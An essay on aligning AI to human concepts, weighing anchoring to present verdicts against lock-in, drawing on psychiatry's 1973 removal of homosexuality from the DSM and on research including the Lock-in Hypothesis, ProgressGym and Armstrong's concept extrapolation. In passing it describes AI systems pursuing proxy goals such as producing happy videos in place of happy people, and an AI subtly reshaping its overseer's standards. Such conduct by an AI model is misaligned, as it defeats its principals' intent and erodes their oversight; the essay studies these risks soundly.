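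## Whether anchoring to present concepts locks in their errors

While the forum owner works out whether a crowd can harass someone, the AI still has posts to rule on. The obvious course is to rule as the owner would today. This is a form of anchoring, which means fixing an AI's target to the verdicts or definitions that people hold at a given time. Critics fear that it leads to lock-in, a state in which a belief, value or category becomes dominant and very hard to change. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

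1. Developers fix the AI's target to the verdicts that people give now.
2. Some of these verdicts are errors, which the people who give them would recognise if they knew more or thought longer.
3. The AI's output influences how people use the concept later, and developers train later AIs on that usage.
4. People correct a concept by using it in ways that depart from its accepted verdicts.
5. Because the AI makes such departures rarer, the errors persist.

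Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave an early version of this argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Social movements change norms partly by changing language. As Black Lives Matter grew, for example, Wikipedia editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and quickly, and went back to write about earlier ones. A language model trained on older text would miss such changes and might keep spreading "older, less-inclusive understandings", a risk the paper calls "value-lock". Bender, Gebru and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up.

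Developers now seem able to update the concepts an AI is anchored to fairly often. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) analyse a year of ChatGPT conversations spanning three successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and three of GPT-4. But an update helps only if people's judgements have improved since the last one, and they may not have if people have been learning from the AI.

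As it stands, the argument shows that anchoring could make errors harder to correct. To show that the errors would persist, it also needs the premise that the AI's influence would outweigh everything else that would have corrected them.

### A classifier from 1973

A past error in psychiatry can help test whether anchoring to present concepts locks in their errors. Until December 1973, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-II, listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. Suppose a hospital had anchored a diagnostic AI to the manual as it stood in November 1973.

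Evidence against the diagnosis had existed for years. In the late 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared the psychological test results of 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of them psychiatric patients, and found no more signs of disturbance in the gay men. But Drescher (2015) explains in *Out of DSM* that American psychiatrists mostly ignored such research and drew their conclusions from people who had come to them for treatment. Gay activists disrupted the APA's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971. A gay psychiatrist, John Fryer, spoke at the 1972 meeting disguised as "Dr. H Anonymous".

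The APA's trustees removed the diagnosis the following year. Thirteen voted for the change, two abstained and four were absent, according to Time's *The Sexes An Instant Cure*. Opponents then forced a referendum of the members and lost it by 5,854 votes to 3,810, according to the APA Foundation's *APA Official Ballot for Amendments Referendum*.

So present verdicts contain serious errors, but the people who give them may be slow to recognise the errors. After more than three years of public argument, 3,810 psychiatrists still voted against the change. If an AI had asked psychiatrists in 1970 which of their diagnoses they would one day reject, it would probably have learned very little.

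The history also suggests that correcting a concept's errors doesn't always require people to use the concept differently. Hooker could use "disturbance" exactly as psychiatrists did and still show that it didn't describe the gay men in the study. But Hooker needed access to people whom psychiatrists weren't treating. The harm an anchored classifier does therefore depends on how it is used. If the hospital used it only to fill in patients' records, it would repeat the error, but researchers could still gather evidence against it. If researchers also used it to pick healthy volunteers, it would exclude every gay man as disordered, and nobody could run Hooker's comparison.

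### What each anchor would have kept

The hospital could have anchored its AI to the manual's purpose instead of its diagnoses. The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer argued from that purpose in the rationale he wrote for the American Psychiatric Association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973). The manual was meant to list disorders, not every way of functioning that psychiatrists considered less than optimal. Otherwise, they would also have to list celibacy, racism, religious fanaticism and vegetarianism. To count as a disorder, Spitzer wrote, a condition must regularly cause distress or regularly go with a general impairment in social functioning, and many gay people had neither.

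An AI that served this purpose would have stopped diagnosing people who were content with being gay. But nobody had written the purpose down. The historian Hannah Decker points out in *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis* that the manual's 1952 and 1968 editions didn't define mental disorder, and Drescher calls Spitzer's definition "novel". The early editions grew out of lists used mainly to compile statistics for public mental hospitals. Spitzer's opponents also had a purpose in mind, since they feared that removing the diagnosis would discourage people from seeking treatment. An AI told in 1972 to serve the manual's purpose would have had to choose between these purposes without knowing which one later generations would approve of.

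A third option was to look for the referent, meaning whatever real mental disorders have in common. Telles-Correia, Saraiva and Gonçalves (2018) describe two influential theories of this in *Mental Disorder*. Christopher Boorse defines a disease as a failure of some natural function that lowers a person's chances of surviving or reproducing. Jerome Wakefield adds that the failure must do harm, measured "by the standards of the person's culture" (quoted in *Defining mental disorder. Exploring the 'natural function' approach*).

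| Anchor | Test for a disorder | A gay man content with his orientation | A gay man distressed by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | The manual lists the condition | Disorder | Disorder |
| Purpose, according to Spitzer | It regularly causes distress or general impairment | No disorder | Disorder |
| Purpose, according to Spitzer's opponents | People with it need treatment | Disorder | Disorder |
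| Referent, on Boorse's theory | A natural function fails, lowering the chances of survival or reproduction | Probably a disorder | Probably a disorder |
| Referent, on Wakefield's theory | A natural function fails, and the person's culture regards the result as harmful | Unclear | Unclear |

Wakefield found the case difficult because people in an age of birth control value sexual relationships mainly for mutual satisfaction, so it isn't obvious that any function has failed. Many Americans in 1973 would have said that there was harm. Looking for the referent worked well for the jeweller's order of gold, but here it might easily have preserved the error. Spitzer later argued, in *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III*, that the dispute was really over a value judgment about heterosexuality. If that is right, no discovery about the nature of disorders could have settled it.

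Even the corrected manual contained errors. The APA replaced the diagnosis of homosexuality with "sexual orientation disturbance", for people who were unhappy about being attracted to their own sex. Critics later asked whether short people who were unhappy about their height were mentally ill too. A successor to this diagnosis stayed in the manual until 1987. The International Classification of Diseases approved in 1990 still had a similar category, according to *Proposed declassification of disease categories related to sexual orientation*.

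The APA had also left unchanged the manual's general definition of "sexual deviations", which covered people attracted mainly to "objects other than people of the opposite sex". It conceded in a footnote that this was inconsistent with the change. If the hospital had re-anchored its AI to the new printing, the AI could have applied that definition literally and gone on diagnosing the same people under another code.

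In *The removal of pluto from the class of planets*, Zachar and Kendler (2012) compare the decision with the one about Pluto. One difference they find makes lock-in more plausible. Pluto stays the same whatever astronomers call it, but the experience of being gay depends on whether people regard it as a disorder or as normal. An AI that told people they were ill could cause some of the distress that Spitzer's test would then count as a sign of illness. So even the best anchor in the table could have produced evidence for its own mistakes.

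### The Lock-in Hypothesis

Psychiatrists kept this error going for decades without any AI. Qiu, He and colleagues propose a way language models could make such errors worse. A model learns from people, people learn from the model, and neither adjusts for the fact that some of the views it picks up from the other were originally its own.

In the mathematical version, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Everyone keeps making measurements that are right on average but contain random errors. At each step, the people report their beliefs to the AI, the AI combines them, and each person combines the AI's answer with their own measurements. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own.

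People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains what they told it. Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the weight of the old evidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, where N − 1 is the number of people and λ₁ and λ₂ are the levels of trust in each direction. Qiu, He and colleagues prove that the group reaches the truth if this product is at most 1, and has zero probability of reaching it if the product is greater. With 100 people and trust of 0.11 in each direction, the product is 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21, so the random errors in early measurements gain 21 percent in weight on every round trip and eventually outweigh better evidence. With trust of 0.09, the product is 0.81, and the effect of the repetition fades.

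Qiu, He and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but it is weak only because the AI adds up the confidence of all 100 people. If the AI took something closer to an average, with λ₁ equal to 1/100, the product would be λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. They might trust it that much about tax law, but the forum owner probably wouldn't trust it that much about gardeners' quarrels. Qiu, He and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group gets larger.

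The model also leaves out the kind of error that worries critics of anchoring. The people in the model would eventually find the truth if they ignored the AI, because their measurements are right on average. Psychiatrists in the 1950s, by contrast, saw mostly patients, and seeing more of them wouldn't have helped. So the theorem shows how a feedback loop could create a false belief out of noise, but not how a loop preserves an error that people already share.

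Tracking where evidence comes from might prevent the double counting. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to detect when several reports repeat the same evidence. After eight rounds of repetition, the models' confidence had drifted about 90 percent less than with ordinary training. But the researchers supplied a record of where each report came from. When the forum owner removes a post, there is no record of how much of that ruling came from the AI.

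### Simulated people and real users

Qiu, He and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on a topic, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an authority, which read everyone's opinions each round and announced a summary. The others then revised their views. On all four topics, the group converged near one extreme. On one topic, the average opinion moved from near the middle of a 0-to-1 scale to around 0.9.

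Some convergence was almost inevitable, because the agents kept receiving one summary and no new evidence. Their convergence on an extreme instead of a compromise is more surprising, but it might reflect a tendency of the model that simulated all of them.

The data from real users are more informative. They come from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations on a site that gave people access to ChatGPT. The researchers sorted 5.4 million concepts from these conversations into a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broader groups above them. To measure diversity, they took random pairs of concepts and found the smallest group containing both. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, diversity is 1 if the smallest shared group is usually the whole tree, 0.5 if it usually contains 100 concepts, and 0 if the two concepts are always identical.

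The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion in the users' messages. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. The trend also bent downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a new version and there were enough data to check. Among the most active 1 percent of users, updates seemed to reduce diversity on all six measures tested, but only two of these effects were significant, and the effect on the main measure was not (p = 0.07). Qiu, He and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and say they don't know why the drops happened.

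Even if every result had agreed, the results would be far from showing that people had come to hold false beliefs. The measure tracks what people write about, and someone who used to ask about five religions and now asks about one hasn't necessarily changed their mind about any of them. People's beliefs can also become less diverse because they have corrected an error. Most American psychiatrists once accepted that homosexuality was a disorder, then argued bitterly about it, and eventually agreed that it wasn't. Diversity of opinion rose during the dispute and fell as the profession corrected its error.

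A newer measurement fits poorly with a simple account of narrowing. For *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) had 27 models write about 155 topics and split the answers into 70 million claims. They measured roughly how many different claims each model made, adjusted for how often it repeated the common ones. In most model families, this score has risen over the past three years, though it would tend to fall if each new version learned from an increasingly uniform public. Still, every model was less diverse than the first 40 pages of a Google search, and larger models tended to be less diverse than smaller ones.

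The material for a feedback loop exists. Graphite's *Five Percent*, a commercial study, reports that as many AI-generated articles as human-written ones now appear online, and that AI systems cite many of them. But testing the lock-in argument would require following a group of people to see whether a particular mistake lasts longer because they use AI, and neither the WildChat analysis nor the work on models' claims does this.

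### Following people's values or predicting them

If the danger is a fixed anchor, perhaps the AI should follow people's values as they change, or even anticipate the changes. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym* to test this. They trained language models on texts from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, and used them to represent the people of each period.

They describe the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way of modelling an agent that can't see everything it needs to know. The model has six parts, (S, A, T, Ω, O, U). S is the set of possible states of people's values, and A is the set of things the AI can say or ask. T gives the probability that values move from one state to another. Ω is the set of answers the AI might hear, and O gives the probability of each answer, since the AI never observes values directly. U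 measures how well the AI has done. Each step lasts a century. To compare the values of different models, the researchers use a questionnaire that converts each model's values into 19 numbers.

There are three tasks:

- In *Follow*, the AI has to match people's values as they change. U is the similarity between the AI's 19 numbers and those of the current century, added up over time.
- In *Predict*, the AI earns more for being close to the values of later centuries.
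- In *Coevolve*, the AI's answers also influence the simulated people, and U depends on how close those people come to the values that later generations really held.

The simplest method, following, retrained the AI on each century's preferences. Two others forecast preferences by projecting past changes forward, one of them more elaborately. The results depended on the training technique. With one technique, following scored best on *Predict*, at 31.7 against 31.3 and 30.1 for the forecasts. With another, the elaborate forecast scored 29.5 and the best version of following only 23.3. The simpler forecast never came first on any task. The researchers call these results exploratory and admit that their models capture historical values only to a limited extent. At most, the results suggest that forecasting can easily do worse than following.

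*ProgressGym* also counts a value as progress because it came later, and the history of homosexuality as a psychiatric diagnosis shows the risk of doing so. Towards the end of his life, Sigmund Freud wrote of homosexuality that "it cannot be classified as an illness". After his death in 1939, most psychoanalysts of the next generation came to treat it as one, and in 1952 the APA included it in the first edition of its diagnostic manual. An AI anchored to Freud's opinion would have been closer to the present view than one that had followed the profession for the next twenty years, and one that had projected the trend forward from 1952 might have been even further away.

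### The case for anchoring

The lock-in argument relies heavily on cases in which a later generation improved on an earlier one's concepts. But people also introduce errors when they revise concepts. Telles-Correia and colleagues mention "drapetomania", a supposed disorder that made enslaved Americans run away, and "sluggish schizophrenia", which Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed in political dissidents. Both were additions to the existing diagnoses, and an AI that stuck to the older lists would never have made them.

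An AI that always adopted the latest definition would have a similar problem today. In *Definitions of "Mental Disorder" from DSM-III to DSM-5*, Telles-Correia and colleagues discuss six official definitions published between 1980 and 2022. They object that DSM-5 put dysfunction ahead of distress and disability with hardly any discussion, and they fear that this could let moral disapproval back into diagnosis under a scientific name. They may be wrong, but a hospital would have good reason to want its psychiatrists to consider the change before its AI acted on it.

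Present concepts have other advantages as targets. Members of the gardening forum know roughly what the owner removes, so they can plan what they write and complain when a ruling looks odd. The owner can check the AI by having it rule on a hundred old posts and comparing the results with the owner's own rulings. This check stops working once the AI aims for a better concept than the owner's, because any disagreement might be an improvement. A member also can't talk the AI into a new rule by arguing cleverly that sarcasm is a form of violence, because the AI follows rulings the owner has already made.

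A fixed concept can even help the people who want to change it. In 1970 the activists could point to a printed diagnosis and demand its removal. If an AI had been quietly changing what counted as a mental disorder case by case, they would have found it much harder to say what they objected to, or to tell whether they had won.

For similar reasons, a known error can be safer than an unchecked improvement. If the owner knows that the AI ignores crowds, they can watch for crowds themselves. But this depends on who the error harms and whether they can avoid its effects. Spitzer noted that officials had denied gay people civil rights because of their supposed mental illness, and had required them to prove that they were competent and stable. Gay people knew about this error, but knowing didn't protect them. Anchoring is easiest to defend where mistakes do little harm and people can appeal, as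 on a forum, and much harder to defend where an official record can affect someone's chances of getting a job.

### When the AI changes the concept it serves

Anchoring an AI to people's latest verdicts is also risky, because the AI might change what people mean by a concept and then satisfy the changed concept perfectly. Everyone would be content with the result, including people who would have objected to it at the start.

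On the forum this could happen without any persuasion. In the experiments with coloured dots, people began to call purple dots blue once blue ones became rare. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the owner always removes the worst 5 percent of the posts they see. Every three months the AI learns to remove such posts before the owner sees them, and the owner then removes the worst 5 percent of what remains. After ten rounds, only 60 percent of posts would still get through (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6), although members were writing the same things as before. At every stage the AI would have matched the owner's latest rulings. If it had kept to the owner's first rulings, it would have removed only 5 percent.

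Real standards are less elastic than this, but recent experiments leave little doubt that AI can change people's opinions. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot. Of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them, 59 percent changed their opinion, compared with 33 percent of those whose chatbot always agreed and 31 percent of those whose chatbot was balanced. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so these figures don't show how many would have changed their minds without one.

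In the second study of *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 12.5 points more than the control condition did. A single tailored message, with no conversation, lowered it by about 10 points. These results are encouraging for correcting false beliefs, and they count against the assumption that an AI's influence always entrenches what people already think. But if one message can change beliefs this much, an AI that explains each of its rulings to the owner could easily teach them its own idea of harassment.

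These experiments measured opinions and beliefs. An experiment on concepts would have to test whether people sort the same cases differently after using an AI, and keep doing so without it. The owner could try a small version of this by ruling again, without help, on posts from before the AI arrived, much as the Duke researchers had scientists rate the same idea twice. This would require old rulings that no AI had influenced, which may not exist for a new forum. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) raises the same doubt about people in general, since models may already have shaped their behavior before anyone records it as "human" data.

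## Letting the AI extend or complete the concept

An AI that keeps to the owner's old rulings repeats the mistakes in them, but the newest rulings may reflect the AI's own influence on the owner. The AI could instead develop the concept itself. It could extend *harassment* to cases the owner never considered, or work out which concept the owner would reach after much more thought and use that.

### When features come apart

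Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has concentrated on extending concepts. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he calls the underlying problem model splintering, which happens when an AI's model of the world changes and the features or concepts its goal relied on break down. If the goal is no longer well defined as a result, that is value splintering. Armstrong's remedy is concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines this as taking a concept, feature or goal from one context and extending it safely to a more general one.

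Suppose an AI earns high rewards for videos of happy people and low rewards for videos of sad ones. Its goal could be to make people happy or to make videos of happy people. Both goals lead to the same behavior during training, because every happy person in the videos is real. Once the AI can produce its own videos, it can achieve the second goal without making anyone happy, so an AI with that goal might fill the universe with videos.

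The second goal fits the training data perfectly, so an AI that looks only for the best fit will choose it. Armstrong believes, but has not proved, that an AI with a good model of the world would also find the first goal fairly easily. Connecting the videos to real people's happiness is much simpler than connecting them to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He thinks most of the difficulty is in getting the right goal onto the list of candidates. After that, the AI can ask a person which goal they meant or look for a compromise.

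Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the two goals as one compromise. Say the AI has 100 units of resources, and each unit can either make one person happy or produce one video. If it spends x units on people, it maximises log x + log(100 − x), which gives x = 50. This wastes half the resources on videos, but an AI that cared only about videos would make nobody happy. The method fails, as Armstrong admits, when the two goals are direct opposites, because then no outcome is good by both.

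This problem occurs in experiments on small systems. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the coin is always at the right end of the level during training. When researchers move the coin, the trained agents tend to ignore it and run to the right.

Armstrong's group also used an even simpler task, in which each picture shows one digit above another. Each training picture contains either two zeros, labelled "zero", or two ones, labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could use any of hundreds, such as the upper left curve of the top zero. The group found that a program can identify the top and bottom digits as the features worth separating if it is also trained on unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one.

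The forum's AI could do the same with posts that nobody has ruled on. If every crowd the owner dealt with was also abusive, the AI can't tell from the rulings whether the owner objected to the crowd or the abuse. If it found a few polite crowds in the unreviewed archive, it would learn that the two can occur separately. It would then know that the concept had splintered, but not which part to keep.

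### From a repainted car to Yugoslavia

Some extensions are trivial, such as counting a car in a new colour as a car. Other concepts can legitimately be extended in more than one way. *Temperature* originally meant how hot or cold it felt outside. It can now mean a quantity in physics, the rate at which energy changes with entropy, or the sensation itself, which neuroscientists study. Human rights have been fairly easy to extend because there is a clear line between humans and other animals, but Armstrong points out that extending them would be much harder if Neanderthals had survived in large numbers.

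Armstrong's slide deck *“Generalised” models* gives the example of a person in the 1980s who could be loyal to Croatia, communism and Yugoslavia without much difficulty. After Yugoslavia broke up, these loyalties conflicted, and probably nothing this person had wanted in 1985 settled which one mattered most. Elsewhere Armstrong imagines engineered people who strongly want to be slaves but don't enjoy it. Our present values support both respecting their wishes and sparing them the misery.

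Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong for AXRP, raised a more basic objection, which is that the world always contains something new. For example, the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, grows almost every day. So all the evidence about what someone values fits both "they want people to be happy" and "they want people to be happy until the blockchain reaches a length it hasn't yet reached, and miserable after that".

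Armstrong first replied that such odd extensions cancel out, since for every one that reverses a value, another doubles it. Filan pointed out that an AI that averages a value with its exact opposite gets zero, and so gives the value no weight. Armstrong then appealed to simplicity, and added that human values don't generally flip for no reason and that people don't want them to. He compared the problem to induction in science, where past observations never strictly rule out a sudden change in the laws of nature.

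That is a good enough answer for the blockchain, because everybody agrees that its length is irrelevant to whether people should be happy. On the forum, the owner doesn't know whether the number of people who write to a seller matters, and the AI can't work that out from a general preference for simple, stable values.

### Value generalisation

In 2026 Armstrong returned to the problem in a series of posts, now calling the skill he wants AIs to have value generalisation. The posts start from the claim that human values are underdefined across possible futures. Nobody can write a definition of *human* or *suffering* that will work in all of them, yet people know what "prevent human suffering" means in ordinary situations and have some idea of how to extend it. (This is open texture in an AI's goals.)

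One of these posts, *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026), argues that extending values is harder than extending scientific concepts. Scientists refined *heat* but could discard vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special force. An AI with the goal of avoiding human suffering can't discard *suffering* in the same way, and has to redefine it. Observing the world for long enough would also settle the scientific questions, but it wouldn't settle the moral choices.

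The claim that an AI can't discard a value concept is too strong for concepts that their holders doubt. Armstrong's own slides list "Honour is vital" alongside more modern values, and few people today would want an AI that was still working out what honour requires after an insult. It has to remain possible to drop such a concept, even if the AI shouldn't make that decision.

Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of generalisation:

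- Naive: the system carries on with the categories it learned, like the classifier that took snow for a sign of a wolf.
- Guided: people watch the system and keep correcting it, so the judgment about new cases is theirs.
- Explicit: the system extends concepts well by itself, and human help is useful but not essential.

He wants the explicit kind, and doubts that any number of human corrections will produce it. His model is the way people handle an unfamiliar situation:

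1. They notice that it doesn't fit their standard concepts.
2. They work out which concepts do apply, or whether they need a new one.
3. They weigh those concepts to reach a verdict, while still watching for signs that they have misunderstood the situation. If a new concept proves useful, they keep it.

In the case of the sixty polite questions, the first step is to notice that no existing rule was written with crowds in mind. The second is to see that persistence, fair criticism and ganging up are all relevant, and the third is to weigh them. Armstrong thinks language models are already good at the third step and bad at the other two. Even an AI that could do only the first step would be valuable, because it could stop when no existing rule fits the case.

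### The small, pale fellow

Armstrong illustrated the weakness by adapting an old story. Plato supposedly defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener then grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this one isn't really human, because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener replies that he fits the definition and that it would be wrong to exclude him.

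Armstrong asked Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's recent models, who was right. Claude sided with the second listener. It noticed the similarity to the story about Diogenes, but it didn't consider that the small, pale fellow might be the chicken.

Armstrong reports only one answer to one prompt, and "fellows" nearly always means people. He concedes that the wording was misleading and says that was the point, but he reports no comparison with human readers, many of whom would surely have made the same assumption. Still, the test illustrates the danger that whoever describes a case can determine the verdict. For example, "sixty customers asked about their order" and "a mob descended on a pensioner" might describe the same afternoon on the forum.

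Readers of the posts raised several objections, including that the test measures what the model can see, not how well it generalises. Plato's students had a chicken in front of them, while the model had only a few words. Armstrong answered that a system with better descriptions of its surroundings would pass this test and then fail somewhere else. He gave self-driving cars as an example of engineers patching one failure after another without removing the cause. He also admitted that both sides can read the evidence as strongly confirming their view.

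Another reader thought that people exaggerate how much worse language models are than humans at generalising, and added that generalising skills is different from generalising values. Armstrong agreed with the second point, and said this was the problem he wanted to solve. A third reader argued that because models learn their values from human writing, those values should extend about as far as people's own do, at least until later training damages them.

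Asked how anyone could verify that an AI had extended values correctly, Armstrong replied that with a good theory of generalisation, people could test, and to some extent prove, that an AI extends values at least as well as any human. This seems too hopeful, because a test needs right answers, and it is hard to see what the right answer would be for the Yugoslav nationalist.

Some of what Armstrong wrote about the limits of AI already looks wrong. He claimed that language models can't infer very far beyond their training data, and that only humans can generalise strongly. But Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) that an Anthropic model has since settled that decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, and its training data can't have contained the answer. He also wrote that fully autonomous cars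 don't exist, but driverless taxis have carried paying passengers in several American cities for years, though remote staff still help them when they get stuck.

We can learn less about values from these successes, because a computer can check a proof and a crash is plainly a failure, but nothing comparable can check a ruling on sixty polite questions. There is also evidence that models generalise values widely but in ways their trainers didn't intend. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, said in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that training a well-behaved model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated ways, and that stronger models are more vulnerable to this. Armstrong argues that if he is wrong about the limits of AI, and AIs will learn to generalise strongly anyway, research on values becomes more urgent.

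### Extending a concept that is wrong

Concept extrapolation is meant for people who trust their concept in familiar cases and need help with unfamiliar ones. The forum owner has a different problem, because some of the rulings in familiar cases are wrong too.

Suppose the forum adds voice messages, and the owner is still harsher on newcomers without noticing. An AI that extends the owner's concept faithfully will work out what insults and threats sound like in speech, but it will also be harsher on newcomers who send voice messages. The better it extends the concept, the more reliably it repeats the error. To correct the error, the AI needs a reason to treat some of its evidence about the concept as mistaken.

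One of Armstrong's favourite examples shows where such a reason might come from. He told AXRP that there is "a relatively straight line" from the declaration that all men are created equal to votes for women. But only someone who starts from the stated principle can follow that line. An AI trained on who voted in 1776 would have learned to exclude women and could have applied that rule perfectly to every new state. The people who campaigned for women's votes used the principle to criticise the practice.

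An AI might be able to correct a concept if it also has the owner's general principles, stated purposes and doubts. Armstrong wants to include people's preferences about their own preferences, which covers the owner's remark that their idea of harassment isn't good enough. The AI can learn from this remark that something is wrong, but not what. When a principle conflicts with a ruling, the owner might decide that the principle was wrong.

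In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss philosophical arguments for much larger corrections, which use the evolutionary origins of human values to call for drastic revisions to them. They propose these arguments as a test, because an approach to alignment that can't handle them is incomplete, and an AI that becomes misaligned on meeting them is probably vulnerable to other failures. An AI that only extends concepts couldn't accept such an argument even if it were sound, but allowing an AI to correct concepts creates the risk that it might accept a bad one.

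### The concept the owner would reach

Extrapolated volition is a more ambitious proposal that does allow for correction. The AI would aim at what a person would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* starts with a simple case. A friend asks for orange juice from the fridge, but there is only lemonade. Someone who brings the lemonade has imagined what the friend would want if they knew what was in the fridge.

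The same method can apply to a concept, and the argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. People have changed their definitions of important things after learning more, and expect to do so again.
2. So they wouldn't want a powerful AI to hold them for ever to whatever definition they happened to give first.
3. They can't just tell the AI to do what is right, because that gives it a word and not a question it can work on.
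4. "What would I conclude if I knew more and thought longer?" is a question it can work on, and the answer depends on the person's own way of thinking.

Arbital gives the example of the ancient Greeks instructing a superintelligence. They might have asked for personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle, and later generations would have had to live with the result. Modern people who would tell it to promote liberal democratic values face the same problem, since after some discussion they would probably want to adjust their "off-the-cuff definition". In an interview with Wiblin (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill similarly argues that locking in today's best guesses could make permanent some errors that nobody can see yet.

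The first two steps are convincing, and the forum owner has more or less stated them. But someone who doesn't want to be stuck with a definition may only want to be able to change it later, which doesn't require an AI to predict the change and act on it now.

One clear advantage of extrapolated volition over following people's latest verdicts is that it starts from the person as they are now. If someone gave the owner a pill that made threats seem friendly, threats would still count as harassment. Similarly, an AI that gradually shifted the owner's standards couldn't use the new standards to justify what it had done. But persuasion is harder to rule out than a pill, because extrapolated volition relies on the owner changing their mind in response to arguments.

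### When reflection doesn't settle on one answer

The owner's thinking might not lead to any single concept. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), the best-known statement of the proposal, names three ways a prediction of someone's volition can go wrong. Spread means the result is unpredictable. Muddle means it contradicts itself, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

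Where spread is large, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. In his proposal, an early version should never guess when there is too much spread or muddle. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely. This is a sensible precaution for a superintelligence, but an AI working on a forum can't always wait. If it leaves the sixty messages alone until the owner decides, the seller may already be gone.

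The result can also depend on the order in which the owner hears the arguments. Suppose a seller argues that harassment is any stream of unwanted messages that would drive a reasonable person away, however many people send it. A buyer argues that nobody is guilty of harassment for doing something that would have been harmless if others hadn't done it too. Both arguments appeal to the owner, who, like many people, tends to accept the first good principle they hear and fit later ones around it. So even after hearing from both buyers and sellers, the owner won't necessarily blame the crowd as a whole rather than any single complaint.

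If the seller speaks first, the owner decides that crowds can harass people. The buyer's argument then persuades the owner only that nobody should get a warning for one polite question. If the buyer speaks first, the owner decides that only individuals can harass people. The seller's argument then persuades the owner that sellers deserve a button to mute their messages, but not that the crowd harassed anyone.

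| Case | Final concept if the seller speaks first | Final concept if the buyer speaks first |
|---|---|---|
| One member threatens a seller | Harassment | Harassment |
| One member sends sixty unwanted questions in a day | Harassment | Harassment |
| Sixty members each send one polite question after reading a complaint | Harassment, so the AI stops the messages but warns nobody | Not harassment, but the seller can mute them |
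| Sixty buyers, with no prompting, each ask why their seeds didn't grow | Harassment if the seller could reasonably be driven away | Not harassment |

In both versions the owner knows the same facts, has heard the same arguments and ends up with a consistent concept. What the owner would think after hearing both sides therefore depends on the order in which they hear them. If the AI simulates the owner's thinking, it chooses the order and so determines the answer, and it might choose based on something as arbitrary as whose message arrived first.

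One reply is that a more careful owner would hear the first argument again. That might remove the effect, and it is a good reason for the AI to simulate more than one pass. But people who have built a whole view around a principle often find new reasons for it, so a second hearing may not remove the effect.

The AI could also try the arguments in many orders and act only where the results agree. Here they agree on the first two rows, which the owner could have settled without help. Ten arguments have 3,628,800 possible orders, though the AI could sample a thousand. If 700 of those led to a concept that covers crowds, the AI would still need a reason to let the majority of imagined owners decide, as it would with a poll of moderators.

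### Which reflection, and whose

An AI would also have to separate arguments that improve the concept holder's judgment from influences that merely change it. Arbital gives the extreme example of a rotating spiral pattern that hacks the human brain, and says the AI should use the standards for valid arguments that the person would endorse. Ordinary cases are harder, such as one critic's example of a novel that reliably turns altruists into egoists without containing any falsehoods or bad logic. An altruist would probably call this brainwashing before reading the novel, but would call it an insight afterwards.

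The AI could use the owner's present standards of good argument, but these may be as faulty as their concept of harassment if, for example, the owner never takes sellers seriously. It could instead use the standards the owner would have after reflection, but then it needs to know which reflection to trust, which was the original question.

A mind that knew every relevant fact might also be so different from the owner's that the owner couldn't understand its conclusions. Yudkowsky's partial answer is to give predictions we can't understand more weight as reasons to prevent an action than as reasons to take one. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for no reason we can comprehend. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying all of it. On the forum,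 this would support holding back a deletion that the owner would probably regret, but not adopting a new theory of harassment that the owner can't follow.

The remaining question is whose reflection should count. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that people should ask whether an AI is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost. The forum owner gave the instruction, but members receive the warnings and sellers receive the messages. Members reflecting together might reach a concept that the owner would never reach alone.

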